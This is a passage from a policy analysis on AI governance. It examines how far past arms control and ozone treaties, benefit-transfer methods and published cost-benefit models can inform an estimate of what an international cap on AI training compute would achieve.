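If deterring cheating requires an 80 per cent chance of detection, but the most access a side can safely allow gives only a 60 per cent chance (both figures are invented), no agreement will satisfy both sides. If allowing more access did not make a side less safe, the two sides in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

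Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. One reason was that the office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

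The INF Treaty shows that better technology can ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that the United States could not accept them either. They later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors of AI chips would need something similar, perhaps a tamper-proof record that showed how much computation each chip had done but revealed nothing about the model or its data. Such a device could help a compute cap succeed more than any change in how much the two sides want to cheat.

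Political scientists have also classified 24 weapons technologies by two features: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The second feature matters because inspectors examining a widely used technology will see many unrelated secrets. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970 were both widely used and hard to tell apart from their civilian versions. Only one of these five led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections.

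The same researchers expect military AI to join this group. Their evidence bears less directly on a compute cap, because they left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, so their sample includes nothing much like an AI chip. Under a cap on all large training runs, inspectors also wouldn't have to distinguish military from civilian AI, since both would count, but they would have to distinguish training from ordinary use, which can happen in the same data centre.

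The history of limits on long-range missiles suggests how governments might make an AI treaty easier to verify. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT talks succeeded a few years later without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The other explanation is that the Soviets moved their missiles into silos but kept space rockets on open launch pads, so American analysts could tell the two apart. If that is right, governments could make a compute cap easier to check by confining large training runs to designated data centres.

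Politics can affect the chances of a treaty as much as technology does. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. A forecast based only on the features of AI would miss such opportunities for a treaty.

### Was the ozone problem unusually easy?

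In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post marking the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol, Tom Dlal called it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that people wrongly treat it as an encouraging precedent for AI, because the problem had been exceptionally easy, with a concentrated industry, very few factories and simple substitutes. Someone replied that frontier AI is also concentrated, since only a handful of companies, all in one country, had frontier models, and that pausing them for a while would not be that hard.

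The objection that CFCs were an easy problem relies partly on hindsight, because the Montreal Protocol itself helped make the problem easy. Dugoua found that patents on CFC substitutes rose sharply only after governments signed the treaty. Still, it was possible to develop substitutes, and chemical companies could make money selling them.

The answer has some support too. Scher estimates that about three factories make the central component of most AI chips, which suggests that the supply chain is at least as narrow as the one for CFCs. The claim about one country is weaker, because a 2025 safety index that Grey and Segerie reproduce rates two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, alongside the American companies. Even if their models are behind the best American ones, a cap that left these developers out would give them time to catch up.

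How much time a treaty buys depends on how far behind the developers outside it are. The gap matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If the best of these trail the frontier by six months and their developers stay outside the treaty, those developers would catch up about six months after the leading companies stop. This assumes that they can keep up their pace without a leader to copy. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas closing a CFC factory ended its output.

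Progress in algorithms also helps developers with fewer chips. If an outsider has 1/*k* of the leaders' computing power and efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, it can match today's frontier after

years = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

An outsider with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up in 3.3 years if efficiency doubles each year and in 1.3 years if it grows sixfold each year, the two ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The wait is longer if the leaders keep their methods secret, and shorter if the outsider gets more chips. Concentration therefore makes a short pause feasible, as the reply in the forum thread claimed. A treaty meant to last ten years would have to control chips everywhere and keep lowering the limit.

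### Which way to move the prior

Several of these differences should lower an estimate based on ozone or missile treaties. The expected private gains from frontier AI are much larger than those from CFCs, and frontier AI has no harmless substitute, so countries are less likely to agree to a treaty or comply with it. Even with full compliance, a fixed cap on compute would limit AI capabilities less as algorithms improve, and it would not address some AI harms at all.

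The small number of leading companies and chip factories should raise the estimate, particularly for the first few years. The possibility of starting with only two governments, as SALT did, should also raise it. If governments accepted Scher's argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too, each would have a reason to hold back regardless of what the other did.

Uncertainty about how fast algorithms will improve and how soon harm would follow mainly widens the range of estimates for a treaty's effect. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is makes a treaty less likely, since, as Mitchell notes, states are more reluctant to change course when the science is uncertain. If states did conclude a treaty, that disagreement would only widen the range, because the treaty might turn out to have prevented a catastrophe or nothing at all.

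Adjustments of this kind don't help if the same percentage reduction means something different for AI. Ten years after the European air pollution protocols, members' emissions were about a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been, which meant noticeably cleaner air for as long as the difference lasted. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a treaty that kept them a fifth smaller would delay developers by only about seven weeks.

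## Why a benefit-cost ratio does not carry over, and what can

A benefit-cost ratio divides dollars by dollars, so it has no units and seems to avoid the problem with percentages. A ratio of 4.8 or 170 looks as if it could apply to AI chips as easily as to refrigerators. Economists routinely apply a value measured in one place to another, a practice they call benefit transfer, and they have tested how well it works.

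### How economists borrow a value

Suppose a government wants to know how much people would gain if it kept a poisonous algal bloom away from a beach. It has no time to survey visitors, so an analyst looks for studies of other beaches. An appraiser does much the same when pricing an office building from three recent sales nearby.

Boyle, Kuminoff and colleagues distinguish two methods in *The Benefit-Transfer Challenges*. A value transfer takes a single figure from a place that researchers have studied and applies it to a new one. If visitors to a studied beach would each pay $30 a year to avoid a bloom, and 100,000 people use the new beach, the estimated benefit is $3 million a year (these figures are invented).

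A function transfer moves an equation instead:

willingness to pay = *f*(visitors' characteristics, size of the change, other features of the place)

The analyst estimates the equation from earlier studies and then enters the details of the new beach. If willingness to pay rises by 50 cents for every $1,000 of income, and visitors to the new beach earn $20,000 less, the estimate falls from $30 to $20 per visitor, or $2 million in total. The equation that relates a treaty's effect to its subject, enforcement and number of negotiating countries works the same way.

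Both methods need similar cases. According to Boyle and colleagues, the EPA's 2000 guidelines call for essentially equivalent goods, similar starting conditions, changes of similar size and similar populations. A transfer from the ozone treaty to a compute cap could pass the test on populations, since both affect Americans, but it fails the others. A function transfer can adjust for a difference such as income if the earlier studies covered a range of incomes, but no treaty in the record limited anything like frontier AI, so it cannot adjust for the difference in what is being limited.

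### How large the errors are

To test a transfer, researchers carry out an original study at the new site as well and compare the results:

transfer error = |transferred value / original value − 1| × 100

If a survey at the new beach found that visitors would pay $22, the value transfer of $30 would have an error of 36 per cent and the function transfer of $20 an error of 9 per cent.

*What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 transfer errors from 31 studies. The median error was 39 per cent. Function transfers had smaller errors than value transfers, and combining data from several studies also tended to reduce the error.

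Some errors were far larger than the median. In slides on the same research, Kaul and colleagues report a mean error of 172 per cent and a maximum of 7,496 per cent, so one transferred value was about 76 times the original. Without the most extreme 14 per cent of errors, the mean falls to 42 per cent. By comparison, commercial property appraisals in the United States had an average error of 11 per cent.

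Even estimates for a single place can differ from year to year. Boyle and colleagues describe a study of eight saltwater fishing sites in Texas, each surveyed in three different years. The equations for the same site differed significantly between years 41 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. This surprised Boyle and colleagues, because other researchers had found that such surveys gave stable results.

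These tests mostly compare similar things, such as one wetland with another. *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers* adds that researchers often design both studies together and give them identical features, which an analyst making a real transfer cannot do. It also warns that the same physical change can have different kinds of value for different people. More bowhead whales mean food for Native communities in the Arctic and better sightseeing for tourists, so a value measured for one group is unlikely to apply to the other. Avoiding a skin cancer and lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe differ at least as much, so expecting an error of only 39 per cent would be optimistic.

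Benefit transfer also carries over only the benefit estimate. The analyst of the beach would still estimate the cost of preventing the bloom separately. Transferring a benefit-cost ratio from ozone to AI is much stranger, because it uses the AI treaty's cost to predict its benefit.

### Why a ratio rewards cost

Applying a past ratio to a new treaty means calculating

predicted benefit = past ratio × cost of the new treaty

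Suppose a compute cap would cost $100 billion. Multiplying that by 4.8, the ratio from Sunstein's global table for ozone, gives a predicted benefit of $480 billion and a net benefit of $380 billion. Now suppose the parties waste another $100 billion on inspectors they don't need. The predicted benefit rises to $960 billion and the net benefit to $760 billion, although the extra inspectors add no real benefit. With any ratio above 1, each wasted dollar raises the predicted net benefit.

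Cost is a less reliable guide to size for treaties than for roads. A road twice as long costs about twice as much and serves more people, so a ratio from similar roads is often a reasonable first guess. But a treaty can be expensive because it is ambitious, because it is badly run, or because people value what it restricts. The last possibility is a particular problem for AI, because the more useful frontier AI is, the more people lose under a cap, and the more good the ratio would predict from that cap.

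The ratio can also change when the harm avoided does not. The ozone treaty, for instance, cost less than expected. If it cost half what the EPA forecast, the ratio was 340 instead of 170, even though the number of cancers avoided was the same. An analyst who applied the revised ratio to an AI treaty would double its predicted benefit because redesigning refrigerators cost less than expected.

A high ratio need not mean a large net benefit either. A treaty that costs $1 billion and yields $100 billion has a ratio of 100 and a net benefit of $99 billion. One that costs $1,000 billion and yields $5,000 billion has a ratio of 5 but a net benefit of $4,000 billion. Blomquist (2025) welcomed a warning in draft instructions to American regulators that such ratios are not meaningful indicators of net benefits (*Advice on guidance peer review of draft circular A-4 regulatory analysis*).

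The ratio of 170 also depends on how dangerous the EPA expected CFCs to be. If it had expected them to destroy 5 per cent of the ozone layer by 2100 instead of half, a treaty with the same text and the same compliance would have had a far lower ratio. Anyone who applies 170 to AI is therefore using an estimate of the danger from CFCs, probably without meaning to.

Finally, the ozone ratio leaves out what could be the largest cost of a compute cap. People could still have refrigerators without CFCs, but a cap would delay or prevent some uses of AI. A medicine might arrive five years late, for example, and the ozone figures include no comparable loss.

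### An estimate built from its parts

The analyst can instead estimate the benefit directly. Every input in this calculation is illustrative. Suppose that governments have concluded a compute cap, and that without it each American would have a 2 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within ten years. The parties carry out 60 per cent of what they promised, and full compliance would remove 30 per cent of the risk. Then

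reduction in risk = baseline risk × compliance × share of risk removed

= 2% × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 percentage points

In a population of 330 million, that is about 1.2 million expected lives. The treaty would most likely save nobody, because there would probably be no catastrophe, but it would have a small chance of saving a very large number of people. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is about $12 trillion.

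The costs are just as uncertain. Suppose that running the treaty costs the United States $0.5 trillion in total, and that the cap delays useful AI systems by five years. Each year of delay means $1 trillion in lost output and the loss of 50,000 lives that better medicine would have saved, valued at another $0.5 trillion. The total cost is $8 trillion. The next table shows the net benefit for three baseline risks, with everything else unchanged.

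| Baseline risk of death | Reduction in risk | Expected US lives saved | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.018 points | 59,400 | $0.6 trillion | −$7.4 trillion |
| 2% | 0.36 points | 1,188,000 | $11.9 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 5,940,000 | $59.4 trillion | $51.4 trillion |

The treaty breaks even at a baseline risk of about 1.35 per cent. People who agree about everything else should support this version of it if they think the risk is higher than that and oppose it if they think the risk is lower.

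Past treaties can provide some evidence about compliance and about timing, which the calculation leaves out by assuming that the treaty already exists. But facts such as the number of missiles the Soviet Union scrapped are not evidence about the baseline, which is how likely AI is to kill people without a treaty.

The baseline also affects the estimated benefit more than any other input. Starting from the 2 per cent case, raising compliance from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the benefit, from $5.9 trillion to $17.8 trillion. Raising the share of risk removed from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the benefit by five, and going from the lowest baseline in the table to the highest multiplies it by a hundred. Even if we knew exactly how well states would comply, most of the uncertainty would remain.

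Multiplying costs of $8 trillion by the ozone ratio of 170 gives a benefit of $1,360 trillion. But if the baseline risk is 2 per cent, removing all of it would save 6.6 million expected American lives, worth $66 trillion. The ozone ratio therefore gives a benefit about twenty times larger than a perfect treaty could achieve.

The estimate is still crude. It ignores deaths in other countries and assumes that 60 per cent compliance gives 60 per cent of the protection. If a single secret training run could cause the catastrophe, 60 per cent compliance might give almost none. The estimate also leaves out discounting. If all the lives were saved at the end of the ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent would reduce the $12 trillion benefit to about $6 trillion. The treaty would then fail the test in the middle row of the table, even if its costs were spread over the first five years and discounted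 too.

### Where Jones's effectiveness figure comes from

Economists have published more careful calculations of how much to spend on reducing AI risk, but these also need an effectiveness figure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, began with Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, in response to which the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP. Jones cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk is even 1 per cent and a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove that risk, more than a year's GDP per head.

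How much a society should spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the risk that remains after spending *x* is

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is the rate at which spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem.

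In the central case, the risk is 1 per cent and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The risk arrives after ten years, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

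Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third of them.

Jones assumed the effectiveness figures rather than estimating them from data. He let the removable share take any value from 0 to 1, and the fraction that spending a year's GDP would eliminate take any value from 0 to 0.99, with every value equally likely. The central figure of a half is about the middle of each range. In a simpler calculation, he called it plausible that raising spending by 1 per cent would lower the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its level. In the central case of the full model, the same increase lowers it by 0.275 per cent, about 27 times as much.

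If spending is five times less effective than in the central case, the best amount to spend is zero. The same inputs for the size of the risk and the value of life can therefore support spending a sixth of GDP or nothing, depending on how effective spending is assumed to be.

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and worried that a large increase in funding could make the risk worse. Jones's model excludes that possibility, because in its formula extra spending never raises the risk. A treaty estimate could include it by giving the share of risk removed some chance of being negative, since a cap might, for instance, push developers into secrecy.

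Jones's question also differs from the minister's. He assumes AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer, so his costs do not include lost benefits of AI. He weighed those benefits against AI's risks in an earlier paper, and found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced mortality. An estimate for a compute cap needs both calculations.

He does see a possible role for treaties. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he imagined international agreements and institutions controlling advanced AI as they do nuclear weapons. He added that AI could be harder to contain, and asked whether anyone could stop eight billion people with access to the red button from pressing it.

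### A judgement about one world in a thousand

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) considered nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters together. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and proposed a set of measures that they expected to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.

In their cautious calculation, the measures cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9, since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, so the measures save at least 181,500 expected American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that sum at 7 per cent for ten years leaves $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost.

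The figure of 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think this threshold is easily met and that 0.5 points is a better estimate. With 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit-cost ratio exceeds 20. Both calculations use the same measures at the same cost, so each ratio mostly reflects the assumptions behind it.

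Several of the measures involve existing treaties. Shulman and Thornley mention reviving the INF Treaty, strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and giving the IAEA more capacity to check compliance. They did not use the record of these agreements to calculate the 0.1 points, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

An analyst also cannot extract a figure for AI from the total, because the estimate of 0.1 points covers the whole set of measures. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The AI measures mainly fund research.

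Shulman and Thornley use historical frequencies where they exist. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has struck about once a century, which suggests a risk of about 1 per cent a year. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering that yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. They have no such record for AI, so they rely on published judgements, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk within a century. They call these estimates the most speculative of the three.

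On their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be worth funding if several countries shared the bill. An agreement can therefore make a measure worthwhile without making it more effective, which a ratio calculated for one country would not show.

### Whether a rough prior is better than none

Someone could object that these requirements are too strict. Governments will decide about AI treaties anyway, and an estimate based on imperfect precedents may still keep people from picking whatever number suits them.

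We can use the record of past treaties to test claims about an AI treaty, though this does not justify carrying over a benefit-cost ratio. Suppose an advocate claims that a compute cap would remove 90 per cent of the risk. Even with 95 per cent compliance, that would require a cap that removes about 95 per cent of the risk when everyone complies. The European air pollution protocols lowered emissions by about a fifth, so the advocate has to explain why a cap would do so much better. A sceptic who says that treaties never change anything has to explain that reduction, as well as the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty.

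An advocate could multiply a benefit-cost ratio by a large cost and get a large benefit without saying how many states would comply or what their compliance would prevent.

However, we cannot use the record of past treaties to check claims about the baseline. Two people could accept the same figures for compliance and risk removed and still disagree a hundredfold about the benefit because they assume different baselines. A minister who hears that history supports an estimate of $12 trillion should therefore ask what evidence supports the 2 per cent baseline.

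### What history can supply for each quantity

A past treaty might inform five quantities, and each needs different treatment. The table shows what an analyst could take from the record for each one and what to change before applying it to a compute cap.

| Quantity | What the record can supply | How to adjust it for a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an agreement | Examples of proposals that succeeded and failed, but no complete count | Lower it for the profits at stake; raise it if two governments are enough to begin |
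| Time | Dates of proposals, signatures and entry into force | Use classes that measure the same interval; add time to set up verification |
| Compliance | Inspection records, known violations and some evidence on enforcement | Ask how easily inspectors could detect a forbidden training run |
| Effect on the harm | A wide range, from no clear effect to about a fifth less pollution | Work out which harms the cap covers and how fast better algorithms weaken it |
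| Value of the effect | Methods for pricing lives, but no baseline risk for AI | Take the baseline from evidence about AI; subtract AI benefits forgone |

The chance of an agreement matters to a minister who is deciding whether to open talks. If that chance is 30 per cent, the expected benefit in the middle row of the earlier table falls from $11.9 trillion to $3.6 trillion. Most of the expected costs fall in proportion, because a treaty delays medicines only if it is signed. The cost of negotiating does not fall, but it is tiny by comparison.

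Delay can reduce a treaty's benefit below its cost. Suppose the 2 per cent risk is spread evenly over the ten years and governments take four years to agree, as Guest forecast. By then 40 per cent of the risk has passed, and the benefit falls to $7.1 trillion, which is less than the $8 trillion cost. If most of the danger comes late in the decade, the delay reduces the benefit by less. The four-year figure comes from the record of past treaties, but estimating how much of the risk falls within those years requires a forecast of AI progress.

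To estimate compliance, an analyst could start from the compliance record of the nuclear treaties and lower the figure if training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. The 0.6 in the worked example did not come from this method, and a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number.

A treaty's effect on the harm is the hardest quantity to estimate from past treaties. The percentage reported for a pollution treaty is a cut in emissions, but the analyst needs the cut in the chance of a catastrophe. It is probably better to estimate this from the details of AI and use past treaties only to check whether the estimate is surprisingly high or low.

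Valuing the effect also relies on a benefit transfer, because the $10 million figure comes from small changes in risk and the calculation applies it to much larger ones. The treaty is worth $36,000 to each American with a baseline of 2 per cent, and $180,000 with a baseline of 10 per cent. The second figure is about twice the annual GDP per head of $86,000 that Gilson gives. People could not pay that out of a year's income, and they would probably value each further reduction in risk less as the payments left them with less money for other things. The $59 trillion in the last row of the table is therefore probably too high, even if the baseline is right.
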